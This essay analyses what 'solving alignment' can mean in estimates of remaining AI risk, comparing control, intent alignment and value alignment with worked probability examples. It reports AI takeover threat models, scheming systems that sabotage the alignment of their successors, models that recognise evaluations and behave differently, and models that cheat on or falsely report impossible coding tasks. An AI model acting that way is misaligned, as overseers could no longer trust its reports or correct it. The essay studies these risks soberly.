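# What "solving technical alignment" means in estimates of the remaining risk from AI

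## What a residual-risk estimate is, and three things "solved" can mean

A residual-risk estimate is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe even though researchers have solved technical alignment, which is roughly the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Such estimates are hard to compare because people mean different things by "solved". Two people can agree about how the world works, including how soon powerful systems will arrive, how careful their developers will be and how likely a war is, and one can still estimate twice as much remaining risk as the other without either being mistaken. One might take "solved" to mean that somebody knows a working method, and the other that no AI system ever seizes power, which leaves different dangers. An estimate's condition is the state of affairs it takes as given.

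### Catastrophe, misalignment and the other routes

The catastrophe is normally an existential one, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the term existential risk into this discussion in 2002, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. His revised definition, in *Existential Risk*, specifies that the extinction must be premature, because humanity will eventually die out anyway. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

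*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists cases that show why the concept covers more than extinction. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never recovering. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. People survive in both cases, but the loss may be on the scale of extinction. Greaves also notes that someone living just after such a takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent, which is a problem for forecasters.

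Authors differ on which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe, and counting more outcomes gives a higher estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no realistic way to regain influence over civilisation's direction. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes the case in which AI systems hold political control while people keep considerable freedom in their own lives. Many other writers would call that an existential catastrophe, so anyone comparing the two kinds of estimate has to decide whether to count it before considering alignment.

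Alignment research aims to prevent catastrophes caused by misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A system can be misaligned without anyone being malicious. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions, to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

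That failure is harmless. The worry is about far more capable systems, and it is based on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set out the argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI superior to humans at virtually all cognitive work. An AGI with goals that its designers did not intend could achieve more of them with more resources and without human interference, so it has a reason to push humanity aside if it can. Critics object that extreme power may be little more useful than moderate power, and that a trained system may have many competing habits instead of a single goal to maximise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that extreme power does help with open-ended goals, and that a system built from habits could still plan and recognise that power is useful. They claim only that the argument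 is credible and do not consider it established.

The outcome they fear is an AI takeover, also called loss of control, in which AI systems seek power, though nobody intended them to, and end up governing the world. This could happen without anything that looks like a coup. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith imagines many rogue systems with different aims still fighting and trading among themselves, while humans end up with no power.

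There are other ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, groups the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control in many ways besides misalignment. Four routes matter most for residual risk. The first is misuse, where someone causes mass harm with a system that works exactly as intended, for instance by using it to develop a new biological weapon. The second is a seizure of power, where a few people with a near-monopoly on obedient AGI use it to subjugate everyone else. The third is war, which *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* suggests could start when one holder of powerful AI tries to sabotage its rivals' projects, and then turn nuclear. The fourth is a gradual loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment*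 (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) analyses how AI could displace people from work, government and culture until institutions no longer need them and stop serving them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that solving alignment may make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a would-be dictator cannot stage a coup with an AGI that ignores orders. Kulveit and colleagues think the gradual route is largely independent of whether alignment is solved. They write that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to stop it.

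### A hundred futures

Imagine a hundred futures, all equally likely as far as anyone can tell. In 20 of them, AI systems take over. In another 10, some other AI-related catastrophe happens instead. The remaining 70 go well.

The chance of a catastrophe that is not a takeover is 10 in 100, or 10%. The chance of a catastrophe given that no takeover happens is a different quantity. To find it, one throws out the 20 takeover futures and counts the ten catastrophes against the 80 that are left, which gives 12.5%. In symbols, with the upright bar standing for "given":

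P(catastrophe | no takeover) = P(catastrophe and no takeover) / P(no takeover) = 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125

Readers often confuse the conditional and unconditional figures. The error is small at these values but grows with the risk of takeover. Someone who expects takeover in 60 of 100 futures, another catastrophe in 10 and a good outcome in 30 also gives 10% to a non-takeover catastrophe, but their conditional figure is 10/40, or 25%. So a pessimist and an optimist about takeover could both publish 10% while disagreeing by a factor of two about the risk of another catastrophe if there is no takeover.

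Conditioning on no takeover discards the 20 futures that contain one. A person who hears "suppose there were no takeover" may instead picture those 20 futures with the takeover somehow prevented, and then has to decide how they turn out. They might go worse than average if takeovers happen mostly in worlds with reckless developers and weak governments. Suppose 8 of them end in some other catastrophe. Together with the 10 catastrophes among the other 80 futures, that makes the risk 18%, compared with 12.5% from conditioning. Philosophers call this operation imaging. It moves the probability of each future that violates the supposition to the most similar future that satisfies it. Greaves suggests, without claiming that the argument is conclusive, that imaging is the better tool for defining existential catastrophe by its effect on expected value. A forecaster who writes "if alignment were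 solved" could mean either operation.

### Method known, systems aligned, no takeover

"Solving alignment" can mean that a working method for aligning powerful systems exists ("method known"), that the powerful systems in use are aligned ("systems aligned"), or that no AI takeover happens ("no takeover"). "No takeover" is a convenient condition for counting futures, but people who talk about solving alignment often mean one of the other two. None of the three guarantees another, though they can sound like stages of a single success.

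*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* is a clear case of "method known", since it takes solving the technical problem to mean having a reliable way to point an AGI at the goals one wants. The essay relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and concludes that any such method would work for bad goals as well as good ones. Some person or group will then choose the AGI's goals, and they may choose badly.

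On this reading, the residual risk also includes the risk of takeover, because a method doesn't reduce the risk until developers use it. Suppose a company knows how to align its next system, but the procedure takes six months and a rival is three months behind. The company skips the procedure to keep its lead, so its system is misaligned and a takeover can follow.

A system can also be aligned without a known method. Training might, by luck, produce a system with the goals everybody hoped for, even if the developer cannot explain why or repeat the result. This would offer no assurance that the next model would be aligned.

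Aligned systems don't rule out a takeover either. Every powerful system running this year could be aligned, and next year a newcomer could train a misaligned one that spreads before anyone can stop it. Carlsmith's definition leaves a similar gap. He counts the problem as solved when someone has built superintelligent agents (AI agents vastly better than humans at almost every cognitive task), can safely use their main beneficial abilities, and has access to the main benefits, provided no loss of control has happened yet. By then a rogue system may already be loose elsewhere, or more reckless actors may hold too much of the world's power. Carlsmith warns that solving the problem in his sense is not "enough on its own", especially under competitive pressure. His definition is somewhere between "method known" and "systems aligned", since it requires only one actor's systems to work safely.

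Conversely, the absence of a takeover is poor evidence of alignment. Carlsmith counts the problem as avoided if nobody builds superintelligent agents, and as handled if people build them but can use them safely only for limited tasks or under tight restrictions. Neither outcome requires a method for making such agents safe for general use. Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban does the same, powerful systems have goals that stop them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Only the third involves alignment. *Success without dignity* argues that the world has a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the field of misalignment research hardly grows from its present size.

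Someone could sincerely report quite different residual risks from the same beliefs, depending on which meaning of "solved" they use. Suppose a working method exists in 40 of the original hundred futures. Five of the 40 end in takeover, because developers skip the method or apply it to too few systems. Another five end in some other catastrophe, and 30 go well. If "solved" means that a working method is known, the residual risk is 10/40, or 25%. If it means that there is no takeover, the residual risk is still 12.5%.

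Even the definition of "no takeover" can vary. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary handover of power to AI as a loss of control. He also excludes a doomsday cult that builds a system to destroy the world, because somebody intended what the system did. Bengio and colleagues use "passive loss of control", which they distinguish from the active kind, for a world that has come to rely on AI so heavily that human control gives way. Suppose that 4 of the 10 non-takeover catastrophes are gradual losses of control like this, and that a forecaster counts them as takeovers. Takeovers then rise to 24, the condition leaves 76 futures, and the residual risk drops to 6/76, about 8%, even though the futures themselves have not changed.

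### Four questions to put to any figure

Even if we know which reading a forecaster had in mind, several questions remain. The first is what the systems are aligned to. A system that tries to do whatever its operator wants (intent alignment) will help a tyrant, while one that acts on good values even against its operator's wishes (value alignment) might refuse. The second is which systems the solution covers, and for how long. A company may have aligned this year's model but have no method that works on its successor or on other companies' models. The third is how aligned systems compare with unaligned ones. If they are much slower, more expensive or less capable, a difference known as the alignment tax, developers have a reason not to use them. The last is who uses the solution, which includes whether the most reckless developers adopt it and whose purposes the systems serve once they obey.

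## What the systems are aligned to

Forecasters who assume that AI systems are aligned may mean any of three things. The least ambitious is that no system seizes power and people can safely use the systems' capabilities. The second is intent alignment, where a system does what its operator wants, and the third is value alignment, where a system puts good values first. A tyrant could have AI that meets the first two standards, so a world that meets only those probably has more remaining risk than a world with value-aligned systems.

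### Control, and access to the benefits

Carlsmith builds the least ambitious target from two goals, which he calls Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control. Benefits means getting access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases and ending poverty. The goals conflict because the obvious way to get the benefits is to build the agents that might escape control.

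Carlsmith calls giving up the benefits to stay safe a "costly non-failure". He calls staying safe and getting the benefits "victory", which is possible without solving the problem in his sense. People who avoid the problem might still get most of the benefits from narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds. People who only handle it might trust their agents with mathematics and use other means for everything else.

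Systems can meet this target and still do a good deal of harm. Carlsmith says an AI system goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or acquiring resources without permission. A dictator who has an AI general invade a neighbouring country is still in control, provided the AI general follows orders and returns the army when asked. The benefits condition requires only that some people could use the systems to cure cancer, whether or not they do. Carlsmith says explicitly that a totalitarian regime could use superintelligence mainly for bad purposes without violating the definition.

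The target also doesn't specify the systems' motives. A system could meet the target because it wants to help, because it has firm rules against lying and grabbing power, or because its operators have restricted what it can do.

### Intent alignment

Intent alignment describes a system's motives. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), called a system intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". Such a system can still make mistakes, just as a travel agent who is trying to do what the customer wants can book a flight to the wrong Birmingham. An intent-aligned system could make the same sort of mistake with a power grid, and better information would make it more competent without making it more aligned.

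Christiano's 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape* divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the effects of AI on the world. A residual-risk estimate that assumes only intent alignment has to include whatever can go wrong with the other two. For example, a system could sincerely try to build a safe successor but lack the competence to succeed, which would bring back the risk of takeover. According to a reader's summary published with the talk, such failures are not very worrying, because a system with the right motives would hopefully check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible.

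The "we" in Christiano's definition is ambiguous. His example of misalignment is an AI that wants paperclips when humanity wants to flourish, but most systems follow instructions from particular people. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to assume a single human operator. A commercial system has at least a developer and a user, who may want different things, and its actions also affect other people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user's preferences, goals and well-being, or other people's as well.

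Even a single operator's intentions can be unclear. Carlsmith imagines a developer whose written specification, read literally, implies that its system should lie about its own safety if it believes a terrorist is questioning it. The developer never considered that case, so it is hard to say what it intended. Carlsmith thinks such puzzles matter less than they seem to, because the most dangerous behaviour is clearly unintended. If a specification accidentally implied that the system should kill everyone, the developer would reject that as soon as it considered it.

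Much practical alignment work aims more narrowly to get systems to do a requested task in the way people like. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports that existing efforts rely heavily on human preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. This is partly because preferences are easy to collect. A contractor can say which of two poems is better, and thousands of such judgements make good training data, but nobody knows how to collect the equivalent for "make society more just". Another reason for the narrower aim is that companies pay for systems that do their work. Developers do train commercial models to refuse some harmful requests, which is a step towards value alignment, but refusing to explain how to make a bomb does not mean that a model is trying to bring about a good future. The success of these methods is therefore some evidence that intent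 alignment is achievable, but much weaker evidence that value alignment is.

### Value alignment

"Values" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six things a system could be aligned with, beginning with instructions. A system may follow instructions too literally, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel also describes an agent that had to maximise its score in the computer racing game CoastRunners and learned to do so by going in circles forever without finishing the race.

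A system that follows its user's intentions would avoid that mistake, but those intentions may be irrational, misinformed or harmful. There may also be no intention to follow. Gabriel expects powerful systems to act at superhuman speed, in which case people cannot direct them continuously. This makes it less likely that a well-meaning system will always check with people first.

Another option is to infer what people want from what they do. But the same behaviour is consistent with many sets of preferences, and people reveal little about what they would want in an emergency because emergencies are rare. People also want things that harm them, and some want to harm others. Gabriel, citing the economist Amartya Sen, adds that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve.

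One could correct for ignorance by asking what people would want if they were rational and informed. This removes mistakes but not malice, since, as David Hume argued, a rational and fully informed person can still want anything. Aligning a system with someone's objective interests would at least protect them from their own bad choices. But it might not protect others, since stealing may be in a person's interest, and sacrificing an innocent scapegoat may be in the interest of a whole society.

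Gabriel's last option is alignment with values, meaning the system does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". He favours principles that combine some obedience with fixed limits. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Since people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose the principles, without first having to identify the true moral theory.

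*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's account of values is too vague to apply. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about actual choices and the part their values played. This would also help forecasters, because nobody can check whether a system meets the condition "acts on good values" without a way to identify them.

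Value alignment can also be more or less demanding. Gabriel's minimalist version requires tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, while his maximalist version requires the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described an early and very ambitious target. A LessWrong page with the same title explains that the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

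The case for such a demanding target assumes that nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence once it was running, and that it would pursue its goals without limit. Even a small error in those goals could then mean losing almost everything. Carlsmith doesn't take those assumptions for granted, and he thinks people could get the main benefits of superintelligence without what he calls "complete alignment".

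### An order to seize the state

Suppose a defence minister orders the AI system that runs his country's military logistics to help him depose the elected government.

A system that only has to meet Carlsmith's target may help the minister carry out the coup. The minister intended it to seek power, so it has not gone rogue, and the alignment problem could count as solved even though the country has just become a permanent dictatorship. The system may also refuse. Carlsmith lists ignoring human instructions among the behaviours that worry him, but if the developer trained the system to reject such orders, its designer intended the refusal and the system still isn't rogue. Since the system can meet the target whether it helps or refuses, a forecaster can't use the fact that it meets the target to predict whether the coup will succeed.

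Whether an intent-aligned system would help the minister with a coup depends on who its operator is. If the minister is the operator, the system tries to give him what he wants. It might ask whether he has considered the consequences, but it would then help him. If the developer is the operator and doesn't want its systems to assist in coups, the system refuses. But it would help the developer with a coup of its own. Treating the developer as the operator means that fewer people can misuse the system, but it gives those people more power.

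A value-aligned system should refuse, but that depends on where its values come from. Gabriel allows either an individual or a society to define them, and a minister who sincerely believes the nation needs him would define them in his own favour. A system with values drawn from society is more likely to refuse. Even then, the minister could divide his plan into innocent-looking tasks, such as a troop schedule and a test of the broadcasting network, and a system given only one of them may have no reason to refuse.

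Refusal could be dangerous if the minister were instead lawfully moving troops to stop someone else's coup. A system that misjudged who was in the right could refuse and leave the government undefended.

### Which routes each target closes

The table below applies the same reasoning to each route to catastrophe. It assumes that every powerful system in use meets the target and continues to do so, and that the operator is whoever uses the system.

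| Route | Control and access to benefits | Intent alignment | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Closes. Avoiding a takeover is part of the target. | Narrows. Obedient systems do not grab power unasked, but one could build a faulty successor by mistake. | Narrows. A system with good values could make the same mistake, or take charge because it judged that best. |
| Misuse | Leaves open. The user intends the harm, so no system has gone rogue. | Leaves open. The system tries to help its operator, who may be a terrorist. | Narrows. The system refuses, but a user could hide the purpose of a request or misuse knowledge that the system produced for good reasons. |
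| Seizure of power | Leaves open. A regime with sole access to the benefits can meet the target. | Leaves open. Obedient systems can replace soldiers and officials who might have refused. | Narrows. The system refuses, unless it acts on the would-be ruler's own values or does not see the whole plan. |
| War | Leaves open. Rivals could use AI to help them negotiate, but nothing makes them do so. | Leaves open. Each side's systems serve that side. | Narrows. Systems refuse to start unjust wars, but those built on different societies' values may disagree about which wars are unjust. |
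| Gradual loss of human influence | Leaves open. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary handover as a loss of control. | Leaves open. Each operator may want AI to replace people, even if nobody likes the combined effect. | Narrows. Systems can warn people and decline to push them aside, but people may still choose to defer to them. |

Carlsmith's target is the least ambitious of the three, but it is the only one that rules out takeover, because its definition includes the outcome. The other two describe only how the systems are motivated, and well-motivated systems can still fail. An estimate that takes intent alignment as given should therefore include some risk of takeover, which an estimate conditional on no takeover would leave out.

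Intent alignment reduces the risk from the other routes no more than the first target does. If the developer is the operator, misuse by ordinary users becomes harder, but the developer's staff can still seize power. Value alignment makes all of these routes less likely but doesn't rule any of them out.

Of the hundred futures, 80 had no takeover, but ten of those ended in some other catastrophe. Four of the ten were gradual losses of control. Suppose the other six were two cases each of misuse, seizure of power and war. Intent alignment might prevent none of the ten. If value alignment prevented both seizures of power and one catastrophe of each other kind, five would remain, and the residual risk would fall from 12.5% (10/80) to 6.25% (5/80). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a forecaster could halve their estimate of the residual risk just by taking "aligned" to mean value-aligned.

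### Whether intent alignment would lead to value alignment

The difference matters less if intent alignment soon leads to value alignment. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* considers whether people with intent-aligned AI would still need to settle metaethics, which it defines as the problem of how to decide on a correct ethical system. Optimists think the AI could do most of the work of settling it. They argue that people would rather have what they would want if they knew the facts and had thought things through than what they happen to ask for today. An operator could tell an obedient superintelligence to find out what that is and act on it. The system would be capable of this and, being intent-aligned, would try. The remaining question, how much weight each person's considered values should get, would be political.

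The argument doesn't require the first intent-aligned systems to know what people ultimately want. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast said he used to think an AI needed to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He came to think that a system that respects people's short-term preferences well enough would let them keep their ability to correct course. Carlsmith also hopes superintelligent AI will help people with difficult ethical questions, and he imagines people still making the important decisions while it does.

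The weakest step is the assumption that operators will ask what they would want after reflection. Many people don't want anyone to revise what they care about. Most people seem content with factory farming, for example, and someone who suspects that reflection would turn them against it has a reason not to reflect. The minister has no use for a system that tells him what a wiser version of himself would do, and he could finish his coup while others were still asking. If he did ask, the answer would reflect only his own values. He might want power even after full reflection, and the system would then help him get it.

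There may also be no single answer to what an operator would want on reflection. Suppose one person spends a year in a monastery and then a year studying economics, and another does the same things in reverse order. They might end up with different values, and neither order is obviously the right one. If the result of reflection depends on the path taken, an AI that tries to work out that result has to choose a path, and so it partly chooses the values. It could also mislead people unintentionally, because a search for arguments its operator finds convincing may turn up some that are wrong.

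Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, is known for raising this kind of worry. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy (roughly, what makes philosophical reasoning good) before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. He also considers whether the wisdom of advanced AI will lag dangerously behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, operators could sincerely ask an AI for guidance and get a bad answer. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that because nobody has established what values fundamentally are, a competent alignment researcher, human or AI, ought to be uncertain about it, which seems to conflict with being fully aligned.

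The values that people start from may also be mistaken, and an AI that faithfully extended them might preserve the errors. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. If these arguments are right, we should drastically revise what we value. Dale and Saad think that, on a wide range of views about ethics and how to build AI, solving the alignment problem requires dealing with such arguments.

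These doubts count against both relying on intent alignment to produce good values and building systems that refuse their operators. If a system has slightly wrong values, the damage may be limited if its operator can correct it, but may be permanent if it resists correction because it is confident in those values. This seems to me the best reason to prefer intent alignment as an intermediate goal, though it assumes that the operator is better than the system. Carlsmith acknowledges that this may be false, since an AI with good values that went rogue might produce a better future than a human dictator.

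Someone who expects intent alignment to lead to value alignment should put a probability on each step. Perhaps there is an 80% chance that the operators who matter will ask, an 80% chance that the question has a usable answer if they do, and an 80% chance that the system then finds the answer and they act on it. The chance that all three happen is about 51%, so an estimate that treats the transition as certain would leave out a nearly 50% chance that it fails.

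### Dangerous knowledge from aligned systems

A different objection applies even to systems with good values. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, whether humans or machines use it. A deep understanding of nature is both useful and dangerous. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern materials and medicine, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen expects a superintelligence that looks for useful truths to find related dangerous ones as well.

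The worst discovery would be what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists. Bostrom calls the idea that one does the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen's candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists who were pursuing mirror life publicly abandoned the work because of the danger.

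Nielsen doesn't expect aligned systems to keep refusing dangerous requests, such as a doomsday cult's request for help making a virus, though he grants that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now do so with some success. Militaries are unlikely to accept systems that withhold the truth from them, and different groups will disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

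These are good reasons to doubt that every powerful system will be aligned, but they have little bearing on a world in which every such system is aligned. The point about neighbouring truths does apply there. A value-aligned system might study how a virus evades the immune system in order to design a vaccine. Once the results are public, someone could misuse them without any help from AI.

Perhaps a system with good values would foresee this danger and keep the results secret, or develop a defence first. People have sometimes recognised such dangers early. For example, physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission. Whether foresight would be enough depends on how easily useful knowledge can be separated from dangerous knowledge, and on whether defence is harder than attack.

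Nielsen thinks the best objection to his view is that institutions usually cope with new dangers as they arise. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses, and they would have superintelligent help. He answers that ASI may advance too quickly for institutions to adapt. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The story shows that experts can fail to foresee a sudden advance, but it is weak evidence that defences against the dangers of ASI would arrive too late.

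Nielsen also argues that alignment research makes the danger arrive sooner. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made ChatGPT much more polite and contributed to its commercial success, which helped start a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen considers aligning AI a subsidiary goal that people have confused with making AI safe, though he isn't against it. If he is right, it would be a mistake to estimate the remaining risk by taking a forecast for today's world and removing the takeovers, because the methods that prevented them would also have brought powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare for the other dangers.

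## Which systems the solution covers, and for how long

A method that aligns one AI system may not work on the next, more capable one. Carlsmith compares a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, with its safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer avoids trouble as long as the frontier stays within the range, but it can make its systems far more capable in a year without making any progress on safety.

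A method might stop working for several reasons. Many alignment methods depend on people judging a system's output, and people become worse judges as the work gets harder to follow. More capable systems can also misbehave in more ways, so developers have more to test for, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. The tests also become less informative. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that AI models are increasingly able to recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour accordingly.

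The previous section compared alignment targets on the assumption that systems that meet a target keep meeting it, but Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem doesn't require this. He admits that one developer may solve the problem too late to prevent a takeover, for instance because its solution can't keep pace in an ongoing race. A risk estimate conditional on the problem being solved in his sense therefore has to include takeovers that happen after the solution is found.

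### Five stricter standards

Carlsmith discusses five stricter standards but requires none of them. The mildest, near-term safety, requires that no loss of control happens in, say, the first few decades after the first superintelligences. This removes early takeovers from the residual risk but leaves later ones. Suppose that 15 of the 20 takeovers in the hundred futures happen in those decades and five happen later. Ruling out the 15 leaves 85 futures, of which 15 end in catastrophe (the five late takeovers and the ten catastrophes of other kinds), so the residual risk is 15/85, or about 18%. Carlsmith leaves this standard out partly to concentrate on the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence, which is separate from using it to stabilise the world. He also finds some ways of stabilising the world frightening, especially those that rely on a lot of top-down control.

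Permanent safety means the world is secure against loss of control forever, either because people know how to build ever more capable systems safely or because they have stopped building them. It removes all 20 takeovers and brings the residual risk back to 12.5%. If a forecaster sets no end date, "no takeover" means permanent safety. Carlsmith thinks aiming for permanent safety means trying to control the future too much.

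Keeping AI aligned permanently might also take continuous effort. In the formal model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an AI population aligned under human control may not stay aligned once it is no longer under that control. If selection no longer favours alignment, the least aligned type present eventually dominates. Humans can prevent this by continuing to offer benefits that favour aligned systems. The result deserves less weight if real AI systems won't multiply and compete as the model assumes. It still illustrates how a world could meet the near-term standard but fail the permanent one.

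Safety at all scales, which is defined by capability rather than time, requires people to be in a position to build and safely use even the most powerful AI agents that mature technology would allow. This would prevent takeovers caused by a careful developer building systems too capable for its safety methods, though a careless developer could still ignore those methods. Carlsmith thinks people today shouldn't try to plan for such systems and would do better to get help from the first superintelligences. If those superintelligences report that they can't find a safe way to go further, he argues, humans wouldn't have found one either.

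Fully competitive safety also requires that the careful developer can keep up with even extremely incautious rivals, so the alignment tax has to be very low. It would prevent most takeovers that happen because developers skip safety work to win a race. Carlsmith asks only that safety be competitive enough to avoid a loss of control, given the rivals who actually exist. Almost every developer has reasons not to lose control of its own systems, so he hopes better information and shared techniques could make reckless developers more careful.

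Complete alignment is the most demanding kind of value alignment, in which superintelligent systems fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. It is the only one of the five that would do much about misuse or a seizure of power. Its effect might also last, because the systems would have a reason to give their successors the same values. Carlsmith doesn't require it because he thinks the main benefits are available without it. He accepts that a few uses would then be excluded, such as telling an AI to rule the world without ever accepting correction.

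### Aligned systems that align their successors

Carlsmith can accept a weaker standard largely because he hopes that aligned systems will help align their successors. If this works every time, a solution that covers the first dangerous systems is enough for all later ones.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, set out a simple version of this plan before criticising it. Researchers first confirm that an initial system, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps them align Agent 1 and collect evidence that it isn't scheming either. Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people do less of the work each time. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the previous agent should be able to align it.

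In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that automating alignment research is at least as promising as leaving all the work to humans. An AI that matches the best human alignment researchers should be no harder to align than a superintelligence. So if humans could align a superintelligence alone, they could also build the automated researcher and then use its help. If they couldn't, they might still succeed with that help. The automated researcher would also work faster, which matters if AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. People could still supervise the research by letting it run and stepping in when they saw a problem.

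This works only if the systems can do the research. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He is less optimistic about conceptual questions, where people mostly have to judge an answer by thinking about it, but he hopes automated experiments will improve the methods for checking those answers.

Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. To decide whether Agent 1 is safe, somebody has to judge what a set of tests implies about situations too dangerous to try, and whether the tests share weaknesses. Suppose three tests would each miss a scheming system 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if half of each test's failures come from one shared mistaken assumption, all three miss it at least 5% of the time. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment a developer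 might deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

The systems also have to be honest about failure. A scheming system could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research, warn of a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation inherits the misalignment of the systems that built it and is more capable than they were. Dishonesty short of scheming could also do damage. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. If a system behaved this way when asked to align its successor, people might never learn that it had failed. Even an honest system could be wrong, and this possibility concerns Bowkis and colleagues most.

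Finally, Carlsmith worries that developers might have capable automated researchers but not give them enough time or computing power. There is already commercial pressure to remove human checks. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and make major deployment decisions, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect AI agents to develop their successors without human involvement by some point in 2027 or 2028.

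The remaining risk from this process depends on whether each handover is safer than the one before. Suppose the first has a 2% chance of producing a system that takes over. If the chance stays at 2%, the risk over ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If it halves each time because each generation is better at alignment than the last, the total stays below 4% however many generations there are. People who find the hand-over argument convincing expect the chance to fall quickly, while those who fear a misalignment cycle may expect it to rise.

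### Evidence from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* noted that frontier models were already helping to develop their successors, and asked whether they could help to align them too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a version of this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published that August. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to correct ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). The agents worked on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor per attempt. For all ten failures, the best method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is some evidence that a fix can carry over to a more capable model, although the models they trained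 were all much weaker than the leading systems.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The humans proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that testing and revising many ideas helps than that the agents are better researchers.

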